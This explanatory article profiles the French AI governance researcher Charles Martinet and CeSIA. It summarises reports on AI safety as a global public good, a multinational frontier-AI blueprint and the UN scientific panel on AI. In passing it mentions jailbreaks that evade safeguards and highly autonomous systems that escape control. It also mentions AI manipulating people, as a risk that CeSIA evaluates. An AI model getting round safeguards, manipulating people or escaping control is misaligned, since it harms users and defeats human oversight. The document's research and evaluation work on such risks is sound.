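# Charles Martinet on international AI safety institutions and global public goods

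## Charles Martinet's career and his policy work at CeSIA

Charles Martinet is a French researcher in AI governance, the study of the laws, institutions and agreements that might keep artificial intelligence under control. He works from Paris, mainly with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a research group at the University of Oxford, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, a Paris non-profit. He co-wrote three reports, which AIGI led or co-led, on how states could cooperate over the most capable AI systems. One treats AI safety as a global public good, which benefits people everywhere whether or not they contribute, so each government has a reason to let the others pay. Another covers who should assess the risks of AI for the world's governments, and recommends two scientific reports rather than one. The third, a memo on the AI summits,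 the meetings of governments that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, proposes a permanent structure for them.

In these reports, "advanced AI" means systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, so a system that qualified when the reports came out may not qualify two years later. An "AI safety institute" is a government body that tests such systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in late 2023, other countries followed, and several institutes now form an international network. Their standing in their own countries varies. Euronews' *Le centre américain de sécurité de l'IA CAISSI sans direction* (November 2026) reported that the American centre had no head and had moved closer to the White House.

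### Career

Two institutional profiles outline Martinet's career but differ on his current posts. The Oxford Martin School's profile lists him as a research affiliate of AIGI and a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists him as Head of Policy at CeSIA and coordinator of AIGI's workstream on international governance. The OECD profile is later, since it describes the GovAI fellowship as past, and it was online in June 2026. It is also consistent with a November 2025 memo that Martinet signed for both AIGI and CeSIA.

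Neither profile dates Martinet's earlier posts, so their order here is approximate. After a bachelor's degree in social sciences and a master's in international governance and diplomacy, both from Sciences Po in Paris, he worked at the secretariat of the European Parliament's directorate-general for external policies. He also worked in the international digital policy unit of the French economics ministry and at several think tanks, including the German Marshall Fund, which specialises in relations between Europe and the United States. The GovAI fellowship, AIGI and CeSIA came later. His training is more in diplomacy than in engineering, and the three reports fit that background. They deal with who convenes governments, who pays and who writes the assessment, and much less with how to make a model safe.

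Martinet was also an independent expert in the process that produced the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code sets out in practical terms how companies that provide general-purpose models (those that can write, program and answer questions across many fields) can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. The title "independent expert" suggests that Martinet took part in a personal capacity, apart from CeSIA's own submissions, but it does not show whether he contributed to any particular passage of the Code.

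### What CeSIA is

CeSIA was founded in March 2024. Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, it explained that its founders thought technical work on AI safety would not be enough. They expected solutions to stall if policymakers and the public did not understand the problem, and CeSIA believed most of them were unaware that AI could do catastrophic harm. It called AI safety "at its root" a coordination problem. France seemed a useful place to work on it because the country was about to host a summit, had expressed strong reservations about the AI Act during the negotiations, and championed open-source AI, which CeSIA feared would make misuse harder to control.

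CeSIA began with teaching. It started ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp in technical AI safety, in France, and organisers have since repeated it more than twenty times across Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. CeSIA's staff also teach accredited courses at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of France's leading science schools, and turned the material into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. Its main research project is BELLS, which the OECD page *Alexandre Variengien* credits to CeSIA's co-founder and head of research. BELLS tests safeguards, the monitoring systems that companies place around a language model to catch misuse, whereas most evaluations test the model itself. Every safeguard tested detected less than 34.2 per cent of at least one set of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.

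CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers, and on the funding site Manifund the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda asked why so small and new an organisation was attempting advocacy, research and field-building all at once. CeSIA argued that each activity helps the others: technical work gives it credibility with officials, and courses bring in recruits. It also said it might narrow its focus, and to some extent it seems to have done so. In his curriculum vitae (Segerie, 2026), co-founder and executive director Charbel-Raphaël Segerie describes a team of seven working on three policy tracks: France, Europe and international agreements. This makes the Head of Policy more central than the founding plan would suggest.

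### Advocacy in Paris and Brussels

CeSIA's most concrete advice to the French government concerned a national body to evaluate AI, in effect a French AI safety institute. CeSIA had close links with the LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, and expected it to set up the new body. France created one, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), whose task the trade publication ActuIA describes as coordinating national efforts on AI security and regulation. It is hard to say how much of this to credit to CeSIA, because *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, from the Institut Montaigne, a much larger and older Paris think tank, had already warned that France was falling behind and called for an evaluation centre in 2024, as a first step towards a full authority created by law.

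CeSIA also answered the expert consultation for the Paris summit, and the final report to the organisers cited its contribution eleven times. In 2026, as France prepared to host the G7, it co-organised a round table at Sciences Po on how to turn broad principles of responsible AI into rules. CeSIA's newsletter issue *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026) lists diplomats from several countries among those present. On autonomous weapons, the same issue objects that the AI Act excludes military uses altogether, and that a French declaration of February 2025 against handing life-and-death decisions to machines, backed by 27 states, is not binding.

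CeSIA contributed to all three drafting rounds of the EU's Code of Practice, and Segerie reports that the final draft adopted some of its recommendations word for word. CeSIA also works on the Code for the regulator, the EU's AI Office. From 2026 to 2028 it is an official evaluator, in a consortium with three other organisations, of the risk that AI models manipulate people.

Judging by another of its newsletters, *Attachez vos ceintures*, CeSIA would like the rules to be much tougher. The newsletter compares the AI Act with aircraft certification. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a catastrophic failure would occur less than once in 114,000 years of continuous flight (about a billion hours), and the European regulator's own pilots join the test flights before the aircraft enters service. The comparison shows well how far apart the two regimes are, but it is less helpful for closing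 the gap, because aircraft engineers can calculate failure rates for known parts and nobody has an equivalent method for a large language model.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA has received the most attention for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign it launched with partner organisations in September 2025. Red lines are limits on what AI systems may do, or what people may do with them, that hold whatever the benefits of crossing them. The Call urged governments to reach an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. It left governments to negotiate the exact list of prohibitions, which made the Call easier to sign but postponed the hardest part of the work.

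By Segerie's count, more than 200 people signed the Call, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, presented it at the UN General Assembly, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drew attention to it at the Security Council. In February 2026, during the New Delhi summit, CeSIA held a workshop on red lines with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. The summit disappointed CeSIA. The final declaration had seven thematic pillars, or "chakras", and CeSIA titled its newsletter on the declaration *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint").

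The Call is Segerie's project more than Martinet's. Segerie initiated it, co-leads it, and wrote about it for the OECD with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It does not appear in either of Martinet's profiles. As Head of Policy he presumably supports its aim, but the Call is poor evidence of his views on the design of international institutions, the subject of his own work.

### The Blueprint for a third AI power

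A memo published on 24 November 2025 is much better evidence of Martinet's views. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that mid-sized countries should build frontier AI together. It lists its 29 authors alphabetically and marks only Martinet as "Lead drafter", while the research archive Zenodo lists him first. He has also published shorter pieces in Euractiv, with the German Marshall Fund and with the Center for European Policy Analysis, but the memo is the fullest statement of a position that can be linked to him in particular.

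The memo starts from the concentration of AI computing power, of which the United States controls about 75 per cent, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Any other country can buy American or Chinese systems, but the supplier can then copy its data, raise the price or cut it off. If the country holds back from using them, it falls behind economically and militarily. The memo calls these outcomes dependency and weakness. It argues that "AI bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and infrastructure but not enough to stay at the frontier alone, can escape both by pooling what they have.

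The economic case is that countries can save money by sharing the cost of training a model, which is the same for one user or a billion. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. A companion post, the OECD's *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, likens training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. The memo assumes that a leading training run costs $480 million in 2025 and that this grows 2.4-fold each year, reaching about $6.6 billion in 2028. The computing cluster for the 2028 run would cost about $20.6 billion. No bridge power could comfortably sustain that spending alone, but a group could.

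The memo's case depends heavily on these projections, which it acknowledges are shaky. It repeats a warning from the research group Epoch AI, the source of its 2025 starting figures, that the method has significant limitations. It also cites another forecast that the leading clusters of 2028 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would make the partnership look unaffordable. As a fallback, the memo argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and that a partnership could bet on new algorithms where it cannot match its rivals' spending.

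Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for American laboratories years ago. It shows how many researchers a partnership might try to "call home", but gives little indication of how many would come.

Abecassis and colleagues argue against relying on open models, which anyone can download, because licences can restrict their use and governments will probably stop companies from releasing the most capable ones once these become dangerous enough. The gap between open and closed models would then widen. They may well be right, but their memo gives inconsistent figures for the current gap. They write in one place that open models trail by more than six months, and in another that some nearly match closed ones, with a lag of only three months. If the lag stays at a few months,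 many governments will find it hard to justify spending billions to remove it.

The independence the partnership offers would also be limited, because it would run on chips from American companies, as the memo acknowledges in its notes. Ending that reliance would require a separate investment in semiconductors.

The memo's institutional models are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. It proposes a few core facilities, shared costs and licences, and appointed leaders who can act without waiting for consensus. Founding members would be at the centre, and others could participate more loosely. Safety is part of the plan but not its first priority. The memo presents responsible development both as a goal and as a way to recruit researchers who dislike the secrecy of the big companies, in the hope that competition for those researchers would push other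 developers to behave better. It gives much less attention to the possibility that a third frontier programme would add to the race.

### Reading the joint reports

In the memo, Martinet appears at least as concerned with sovereignty and bargaining power as with catastrophic risk. As lead drafter he was writing for the group, and the other 28 authors include Segerie and Bengio. But he is unlikely to have taken on the drafting if he disagreed with the central argument.

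The three reports on cooperation between states are weaker evidence of Martinet's own views, because each states that authorship does not imply agreement with every point. The summit memo is the closest to his own work. He is one of its four primary authors, out of 30 in all, so it is reasonable to assume that he supports its main proposals. He is one of 24 authors on the report about scientific assessments and one of 16 on the report about global public goods. His name on those two is evidence that he found the general argument worth supporting, but not that he endorses any single recommendation. An idea can be attributed to him with more confidence if it also appears in the Blueprint, as does the summit memo's preference for a small core of committed states with a wider circle around it.

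The same caution applies to CeSIA's publications, perhaps more so from mid-2026. CeSIA's *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, a recruitment notice with a deadline of 22 May 2026, advertised for a Head of Policy Analysis to lead the organisation's AI policy writing and publications.

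## AI safety as a global public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether the economic concept of a public good can help governments deal with the dangers of advanced AI. They use it to explain why countries and companies may all want safer AI and still not pay for it. The joint first authors, Kayla Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel, both work at AIGI and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Martinet is one of 14 co-authors, along with academics at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities and staff of Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published the report on 11 March 2025.

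### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one party's use of it leaves less for everyone else, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Together these properties give four types of good, and the report has an international example of each:

- **Private good** (rivalrous and excludable): a cross-border oil reserve. Its owners can refuse to sell, and nobody can burn the same barrel twice.
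- **Club good** (excludable but not rivalrous): a satellite network. The operator can shut out anyone who has not paid, but an extra user takes almost nothing from the others.
- **Common good** (rivalrous but not excludable): fish in the ocean. It is hard to keep any fleet out, and every catch leaves fewer fish.
- **Public good** (neither rivalrous nor excludable): a stable climate. No government can stop its neighbours from enjoying it, and their enjoyment takes nothing away.

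AI safety resembles a stable climate when it prevents harm that would cross borders. If a developer's precautions prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, they protect countries that spent nothing on them, but a hospital that tests its diagnostic software mostly protects its own patients. Blomquist and colleagues' definition of safety covers both kinds of risk, from bias and privacy violations to the loss of human control, but the concept of a global public good fits the catastrophic risks much better than the everyday ones.

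### Why countries may spend too little on safety

Suppose that ten countries would each gain 1 from a safety measure that costs 5 to provide. The measure is worth having, because the total gain is 10. But a country that paid for it alone would lose 4, while the other nine would each gain 1 for nothing. Every country does best by waiting for another to pay, so nobody pays. If all ten split the cost equally, each would pay 0.5 and come out ahead, but each would do better still by free riding, which means leaving the others to pay.

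The economist Mancur Olson explained the free-rider problem in 1965, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies his reasoning to AI governance. Governments usually address the problem within a country through taxes, which force everyone to contribute, but no international body can tax states in that way. Companies have a similar problem, because a developer pays the whole cost of its safety work and gets only part of the benefit.

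A country may provide a public good even when others free ride. Suppose one of the ten countries would gain 6 from the measure instead of 1. It would pay the 5 itself for a net gain of 1, and the other nine would benefit without paying. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might provide AI safety in this way, for example by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests. They add that great powers acting alone could also intensify the race between them.

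*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes racing from free riding. A free rider is glad to see someone else pay for safety. In a race, the country that pays also falls behind its rival. If that lost ground reduces the privileged country's payoff by 2, its net gain of 1 becomes a net loss of 1, and it no longer has a reason to fund the safety measure.

More safety research may not be enough to stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that compete while safety work advances at a fixed rate. In a version where danger rises steadily as capabilities outrun safety, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the maximum pace of development. A literature review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), found that papers on racing broadly agree that competition undermines precautions, but disagree, mainly over whether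 developers and states could make cooperation credible and enforceable. Public goods theory explains why cooperation is needed but covers enforcement much less.

### Three ways in which contributions add up

How much a country's contribution matters depends on how it combines with everyone else's. Blomquist and colleagues describe three ways contributions can combine. Suppose that countries A, B and C contribute 8, 5 and 1 units of safety effort. The table shows how much protection they all receive in each case, and how much they would receive if either C or A contributed two more units.

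| How contributions combine | Protection at 8, 5 and 1 | If C adds two | If A adds two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort (the sum counts) | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link (the smallest counts) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Single best shot (the largest counts) | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The report's AI example of aggregate effort is the joint development of standards for assessing safety. It compares this with controlling ozone-depleting chemicals, which needed both the countries that made them and the countries that used them. Participation has to be broad, or developers may move to places with lighter rules, which the report calls "regulatory flight". This risk suggests that standards are partly a weakest-link problem too, since a developer could escape an agreement by moving to a country that hasn't joined it.

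The weakest-link example is basic safety capacity and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. Unsafe development in one country could endanger all the others, much as a disease that one health service misses can spread abroad. Country A gains nothing by doing more at home, but it gains a good deal by paying for country C to catch up. Rich countries can therefore protect themselves by helping poorer ones.

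The authors suggest a breakthrough in formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, as an example of the single best shot. Once one laboratory found the method, everyone could use it. Extra research in C would add nothing unless it overtook A's, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the strongest teams and then distribute the result. A privileged group is also most useful here, because one willing country is enough.

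The authors expect a sensible strategy to combine all three models. They do not say which dangers of advanced AI fall mainly under which model, although the answer would largely determine where the money should go.

### Which good is it?

Blomquist and colleagues concluded that AI has no single equivalent to clean air, a simple goal that environmental campaigners can ask for. They list seven candidates: technical safety, scientific understanding, the ability to govern AI, infrastructure for development, human agency, a shared stock of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve the public. Participants at a December 2024 workshop on the paper suggested the last three.

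Four documents from 2024 show how much the choice can vary. Two are short declarations, one from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice and the other signed in Manhattan during the UN General Assembly. The third is a report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the fourth is *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The table follows Blomquist and colleagues' reading of them.

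| Document | Written by | What it treats as the public good | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Venice, September | Leading AI scientists from China and the West | Safety protocols and verification methods | Preventing catastrophe |
| Manhattan Declaration, September | 21 AI researchers and policy specialists | Scientific knowledge about AI | Wide participation in research |
| Shanghai report, July | Government and academic institutions | The ability to govern AI | Safety alongside reliability and fairness |
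| UN advisory body, September | Experts from several sectors | Knowledge, standards, capacity and infrastructure | Development and inclusion |

The Venice statement has the narrowest subject and some of the most demanding proposals, which Gardels reproduces in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and wanted developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross agreed red lines. They also proposed global funds for research on safety and verification, which should eventually reach a third of AI research and development. The UN advisory body's proposals are as much about access to AI as about its dangers. They include a scientific panel, a network for building capacity and a global fund to narrow the "AI divide".

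The classification is less neat than it looks in the table. Blomquist and colleagues write in their main text that the Manhattan Declaration treats scientific knowledge as the public good, but in their appendix they write that it promotes AI itself as one. Two of them, Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, also appear to have worked on the Shanghai report, so the group is not entirely made up of outside observers.

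Their most useful step is to separate the public good from the tools for providing it. In public health, for example, everyone benefits when a disease disappears, but a vaccine dose is rivalrous and excludable. In AI, the good might be that the world's AI systems are safe and controllable, while the tools include testing methods, technical standards, computing power and trained staff. The good remains public even though a company can patent a testing method or keep it secret, and a specialist who works for one government is not available to another.

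This refutes the argument that safety cannot be a public good because companies keep their safety research to themselves. It also means that calling safety a public good does not settle which tools anyone should share. The authors leave open whether even scientific knowledge is a public good in its own right or only a tool. That question bears on the international scientific assessments covered in another of Martinet's joint reports.

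### Objections to the framing

Blomquist and colleagues raise most of the serious objections themselves. One is that if everyone is responsible for safety, the few who create the danger may avoid being held responsible. A small number of companies and states build advanced AI, and the moral case for holding them to account is clear. The authors propose starting with national and regional rules, where it is obvious who answers for what, and building international rules on top of them. Nuclear safety, aviation and food safety all developed in roughly this way, but accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States drove much of that progress. The authors also warn that adding safety measures to AI will be far harder after deployment, and that the chance to correct mistakes may disappear. If they are right, the historical pattern may be too slow for AI.

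The entanglement of safety with capabilities is a harder problem. A method that lets researchers see how a model works may help them oversee it, but may also help them build a more powerful one, so a state that shares the method could strengthen a rival. The authors propose sharing what can be separated from capabilities, and passing more sensitive results through trusted intermediaries or disclosing them selectively. They count monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms as separable. They list alignment research (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) and work that makes models more reliable among the entangled areas.

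The line between the two groups is not very firm. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, is the authors' main example of entanglement, yet they later include interpretability tools among the work that developers could credibly separate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which scientists from several regions drew up, has since supported selective sharing too, arguing that competitors gain from sharing certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. Sharing this much smaller set is probably more realistic than sharing AI safety work as a whole.

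Entanglement also makes it easier to describe an advance in capabilities as an advance in safety, a practice called "safety-washing". If governments created funds on the scale the Venice scientists proposed, laboratories would have a strong reason to relabel capabilities work as safety work. Blomquist and colleagues recognize that this could discredit the whole approach. They have no remedy yet, but they call for research into measurements and audits that could distinguish real safety improvements from superficial ones.

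Developing countries have a different complaint, that they did little to create the risks of advanced AI and that safety rules might slow their access to the technology. The authors note that poorer countries raised similar fears about limits on emissions, which led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention. They also cite critics who see the language of global public goods as a way for powerful states to impose uniform duties for a problem those states caused. The authors do not think developing countries can rely on the promise, made by some, that safe AI will eventually make every economy richer. They recommend giving these countries technical help and a real part in decisions.

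Evidence from 2026 suggests that this disagreement persists. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The weakest-link model partly reconciles these priorities, because training regulators and testers in poorer countries serves both. The model offers less to a government that mainly wants computing power.

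The last objection is that a firm that has to give away its safety advances may invest less in making them. Blomquist and colleagues ask for incentives that preserve private investment but do not design any. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more specifically that one careless developer could devastate the whole AI industry, so each firm's safety partly benefits its competitors, and each has a reason to cut corners. A government mandate that made all of them take more care might raise their profits as well as public welfare, by preventing a disaster that would turn the public against AI. Under such a mandate, every firm would have to contribute to safety, but none would have to publish its research.

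In the report, the authors decline three times to advocate specific policies and instead offer a research agenda. One of its questions is how far the language of global public goods has driven collective action at all. Yet on the closing page they call for treating AI safety as "a fundamental public good requiring coordinated global action". They still do not specify the action, so they do not formally contradict themselves, but they recommend the label before they know whether it helps produce collective action.

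### China's claim that AI itself is a public good

Four months after the report appeared, China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The official English text, on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". A translation by Sinocism, a newsletter about China, has the more cautious wording that AI "can also serve as" such a good. A foreign ministry spokesperson was blunter, telling journalists that "Artificial intelligence is a global public good", according to KBC's *Toward a Shared Future*.

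Calling AI safety a public good means that everyone benefits when AI does no harm, whoever paid to prevent it, while calling AI itself a public good means that everyone should be able to use it. The second claim is mostly wrong as a description of today's technology, because a supplier can cut off a country's access, which is the danger that Martinet's Blueprint memo warns of. It makes more sense as an aim. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) quoted President Xi Jinping as saying that AI "should be" an international public good.

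Open models come closest to being a global public good. China has released many of them, and *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts their total downloads at more than 10 billion. But users need computing power to run them, which is rivalrous. Openness can also conflict with safety, because a developer cannot recall every copy of a model that turns out to be dangerous.

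Chinese officials also use "international public goods" for services that China supplies. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China was committed to providing them. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Most of these are not public goods in the economists' sense, because only one person can take each training place and China can decide which countries get the warning system. They are foreign aid, and some of it may be very useful.

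The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) launched at the same conference with 29 founding members. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), observes that WAICO presents safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. Blomquist and colleagues, by contrast, treat the spread of capabilities partly as a risk of sharing safety research. Two negotiators could easily agree that AI involves "public goods" while having opposite ideas of what to share.

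Neither meaning is exclusively Chinese or Western, though. Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, took part in the Venice dialogue, and the Shanghai report of 2024 had "AI safety" in its title. The Action Plan's separate point on safety calls for risk assessment, testing and shared information about threats, and Xi called in his speech for AI to remain "always under human control". Western writers also mix the two claims. Gardels puts AI safety in the headline but writes in the article of "regulating AI as a global public good". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one, even where the words match.

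Governments may be able to cooperate without settling any of this. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that major powers increasingly agree on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that escape control. It also finds growing support for testing models before release and reporting serious incidents promptly. The commentary argues from each state's interest in avoiding disaster and never mentions public goods. Its argument is close to the logic of a privileged group, in which a country pays for safety because the harm it would suffer itself is reason enough.

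## Two international scientific reports on AI risk

Governments that want to act together on AI need some agreement about what it can do and how dangerous it is. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) consider who should provide the scientific basis for that agreement. They recommend two reports: a broad one that governments help to write through the UN, and a faster one on advanced AI that independent scientists control. The lead authors are Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, and Claire Dennis of GovAI. Martinet is one of the co-authors.

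The paper grew out of a workshop that AIGI and Carnegie held in July 2024 under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Carnegie published the paper on 27 August, while UN members were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy whose drafts included a scientific panel on AI. The authors therefore had a real chance to influence the panel's design.

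### The report commissioned at Bletchley

One international assessment already existed, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, since renamed the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and an interim version came out in May 2024. It covered what advanced systems can do, how well researchers can test them and reduce the risks, and specific dangers such as malicious use. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN had representatives on an advisory panel that could comment and record dissent, but Bengio had editorial control.

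Pouget and colleagues thought the report was a considerable achievement given the time and resources available, but too limited to serve every government. It covered only risks, and it left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect societies widely. Ireland's representative objected that its tone was "excessively negative". Most of the participating countries were rich, Britain had set the procedure alone, and the writers could not use secret or proprietary data. The initial mandate was for only one year.

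### Why one report would not be enough

The authors' ideal assessment would come out at least once a year, cover every important issue, use the newest data and have the trust of governments everywhere. They argue that no single organisation could manage all of this.

Their main reason is that drafting a report with many governments is slow. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to draft, but they may also weaken conclusions they dislike. Critics have accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Governments are most tempted to weaken conclusions when the evidence is limited, as it is for the likelihood of future AI disasters.

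Scope causes a similar difficulty. A report on advanced AI alone would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the economic benefits. The authors include China, France and many poorer states in this group. A report on everything would lose coherence and give governments more to disagree about, and Britain or the United States might complain that it drew attention away from the risks.

The authors also point out that official assessments usually rely on peer-reviewed research, while AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for review and companies keep much of the newest data to themselves. This is a weaker reason for having two reports, because any institution can accept unreviewed work, as the Bletchley report did. The argument for two reports depends mostly on the first point, that government involvement gives a report political weight but also makes it slower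 and less independent.

### A broad UN report written with governments

The paper first recommends that the UN bring governments together, which is what it does best. Scientists and officials would spend several years writing a report on the benefits as well as the risks of AI, with separate working groups so that every country found something relevant to it. The authors compare three existing bodies that involve governments to different degrees.

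| Body | What governments do | Drawbacks, according to Pouget and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | Representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line | Takes five to seven years; increasingly politicised |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | States help set the scope and approve the summary, usually in less detail | Less consistent and less relevant to policy |
| UNSCEAR (effects of radiation) | Governments provide data, commission reports and review drafts, but do not approve them | Suits a stable field; only 31 countries on the committee |

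They prefer something like the IPCC, although they admit it may be too ambitious, since later bodies have not matched its influence. Line-by-line approval is tedious, but a government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it, and the officials who negotiated it know what it says. IPBES is more flexible. It forms and dissolves working groups as needed and accepts government reports, other unreviewed sources, and indigenous and local knowledge.

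The authors think the UNSCEAR model would work less well for AI. Radiation science changes slowly, and UNSCEAR doesn't cover the economic benefits of nuclear technology or safety standards. AI changes quickly and is closely tied to money and national security. They warn that a UN process led only by scientists could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states.

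### A yearly report on advanced AI

The second recommendation is to continue the Bletchley report in a more permanent form. Independent academics from many countries would keep editorial control and publish at least once a year. Policymakers might only endorse the list of questions. This independence would let the writers attempt forecasts and scenarios, which governments would probably fight over. An international organisation would replace Britain as the secretariat.

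The authors judge possible hosts by four criteria. Competence means resources, expertise and connections. Independence means that no government, company or viewpoint captures the work. Robustness means that the work can survive disputes among the host's members or funders. Global inclusiveness requires broad participation, including at least the states that do most to build and use advanced AI.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
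|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes have technical staff and contacts in industry, but in 2024 they were new, and their network consisted of ten friendly countries and the EU. The OECD has long experience producing yearly expert reports, but its 38 members are mostly rich and aligned with the West. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, has the widest membership, but it raises money project by project and has less standing with companies.

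Pouget and colleagues call these ratings preliminary and do not choose among the options. But China was in neither the institutes' network nor the OECD, and it was unclear whether either would let it take part as an equal. Unless they did, a strict reading of the paper's minimum for inclusiveness would rule out both and leave the International Science Council.

They advise against making the UN the host. It lacked a secretariat with as much technical knowledge as Britain's institute, and running a political report alongside a scientific one could compromise the scientific report. But they add that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

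Whoever hosted the report would need information that companies do not publish, such as test results, usage data and records of harm. The authors suggest that "trusted intermediaries" collect this information, remove or combine the sensitive details, and pass the rest to researchers. AI safety institutes could do this, although companies may be warier of a body that also regulates them, such as the EU's AI Office. Legal reporting duties, or protection from liability for firms that disclose honestly, could give companies a reason to provide accurate data.

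### Coordination without dependence

The third recommendation is to link the reports loosely. The UN could sign a memorandum asking for the scientists' report each year as an input to its own, and the two bodies could exchange observers, share some advisers and hold joint events. This would give the scientists political influence and the UN technical depth.

Closer ties between the two reports could damage both. If the scientists had to wait for the UN before publishing, a diplomatic dispute could delay their findings, and pressure to make the two texts agree could change those findings. The UN would lose the trust of some members if it relied entirely on an outside group for its account of advanced AI. The authors note that formal links are not essential. In the 2000s, Britain alone commissioned the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, and the UN used it widely because it was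 good.

### How the UN designed its panel

When UN members adopted the Compact in September 2024, they decided to create a panel, but they took another eleven months to settle the details. A March 2025 draft proposed an advisory committee of 40 people, elected by the General Assembly, and an expert committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed replacing the advisory committee with a council of 40 states. Robert Trager, AIGI's co-director, had been a core contributor to the 2024 paper, and their proposal kept that paper's idea that governments should approve the UN's text.

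To save time, Morse and her co-authors replaced the IPCC's consensus rule with a two-thirds vote. In a council of 40, any 27 states could adopt the report or amend a sentence, and a state that disagreed could add a footnote. Blocking publication would take 14 governments rather than one.

The UN General Assembly's final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), creates a single Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, without such a council. The Panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel writes one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and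 can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its co-chairs hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but no clause lets governments approve or amend the Panel's text.

The UN therefore chose roughly the scientist-led design that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. The design is closest to UNSCEAR's but involves governments even less, since the resolution does not provide for states to review drafts. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) noted that both critics and supporters quickly called the Panel an "IPCC for AI". The nickname is misleading about the role of governments, which was the 2024 paper's main concern.

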